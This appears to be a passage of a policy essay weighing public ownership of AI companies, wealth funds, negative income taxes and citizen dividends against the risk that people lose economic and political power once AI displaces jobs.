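Suppose the founders of an AI company kept one special share with 50.1 per cent of the votes. If the government gave every ordinary share to the public, citizens would receive any dividends on those shares but could not outvote the founders. Half of the ordinary shares would carry at most about 25 per cent of the votes. Sanders's bill seems designed to address this problem, since it would require companies to hand over equity in exact proportion to what is outstanding, but it is unclear how a company could hand over half of a single share.

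One argument for withholding votes from shareholders is that investors who wanted higher profits could vote out directors who delayed a dangerous product. Millions of citizens who lived on AI dividends might do the same. Amodei presents the trust as a way to hold Anthropic to its mission, but the trust's members do not answer to voters, and the company can amend the trust's powers.

Even very large gifts need not change who is in charge. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth. Founders who held a special share like the one above could do the same and still control the company, much as a donor in a Greek city could pay for a bath-house and keep power.

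### Scoring policies for empowerment

Economists usually judge a benefit by its effect on incomes, employment and the budget. In *Economic Policy for AGI*, Jacobs and Imas (2026), who work at Google DeepMind, also consider its effect on people's political position. They evaluate eleven policies under separate headings for "agency and democratic empowerment" and "welfare and resilience", and consider whether each policy is feasible and would last across different futures. Google DeepMind has since launched an institute to debate the consequences of AGI, including how to give everyone a stake in the growth (Constantin, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*).

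The headings are separate because a single total could let a large income offset a loss of power. A generous UBI might score very well on welfare but leave citizens with only their votes to defend it.

A related Google DeepMind paper, also called *Economic Policy for AGI*, compares twenty-four policies using an automated evaluation by multiple agents. It recommends a negative income tax as the foundation, supported by targeted industrial policy. Under such a tax, the state tops up low incomes and reduces the payment as people earn more. For example, if the guaranteed income were $15,000 and the payment fell by 50 cents for each dollar earned, someone who earned $10,000 would receive another $10,000, and payments would stop at earnings of $30,000.

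The paper calls this a "least regret" strategy, one that should turn out reasonably well in very different futures. That is plausible for people's incomes, because the payments rise automatically when wages fall. If nobody had a job, however, it would amount to a UBI for everyone without much capital, and the companies would still belong to their existing owners. It gives citizens no more control than a UBI does.

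### Objections to public ownership

Many critics of public ownership worry that it would give the government too much power. Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, argues that Sanders's plan would give the government major control over the companies and a reason never to let them fail. The bill forbids using the fund's money for bailouts, but Congress could pay for them from other sources.

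Control is the more serious problem for political disempowerment. In one of Hadshar's examples, a head of state fills the army with AI systems that are loyal to him personally. A company could obstruct him by refusing to build them, but he could overcome that refusal more easily if he had also gained influence over half of the company's votes. Amodei thinks that neither governments nor companies can safely have full control of very capable AI, and that each needs checks on its power. A fund that held non-voting shares would avoid combining government and company power, but it would give the public only money.

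Public ownership would also give the regulator a financial interest in the companies' profits. If a safety rule reduced the value of the AI companies by 10 per cent, Sanders's fund would lose $700 billion, and the yearly payments would fall by about $100 a person. Voters might then oppose the rule, and UBC in AI shares would give them the same reason to. Governments already face a weaker version of this conflict whenever they tax a profitable industry. Norway owns about two thirds of its main oil company and manages the conflict partly by keeping safety inspectors separate from the officials who look after its shares. But oil provides a smaller part of Norwegians' income than AI would in an economy without jobs.

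These proposals may also be unnecessary. Cameron sees no need for new institutions just because the technology is new. Acemoglu told Guggenheim that AI was likely to displace about 10 per cent of jobs within a decade, which would be painful but would leave most people with work and the bargaining power that comes with it. Ordinary taxes and unemployment benefits might then be enough. In that case, a government that had taken over half of the AI industry would have accepted the dangers of state ownership for little gain.

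Waiting until the jobs have gone would be risky, because workers could press for a share of ownership now, while employers and the state still need them. Trammell and Ho expect AI to widen the range of technically possible ways to share control, but warn that the range of politically possible ones may begin to shrink. Anthropic's plan postpones wealth funds and basic income until unemployment reaches a level no country has planned for. By then, the people who need them might no longer be able to insist on them.
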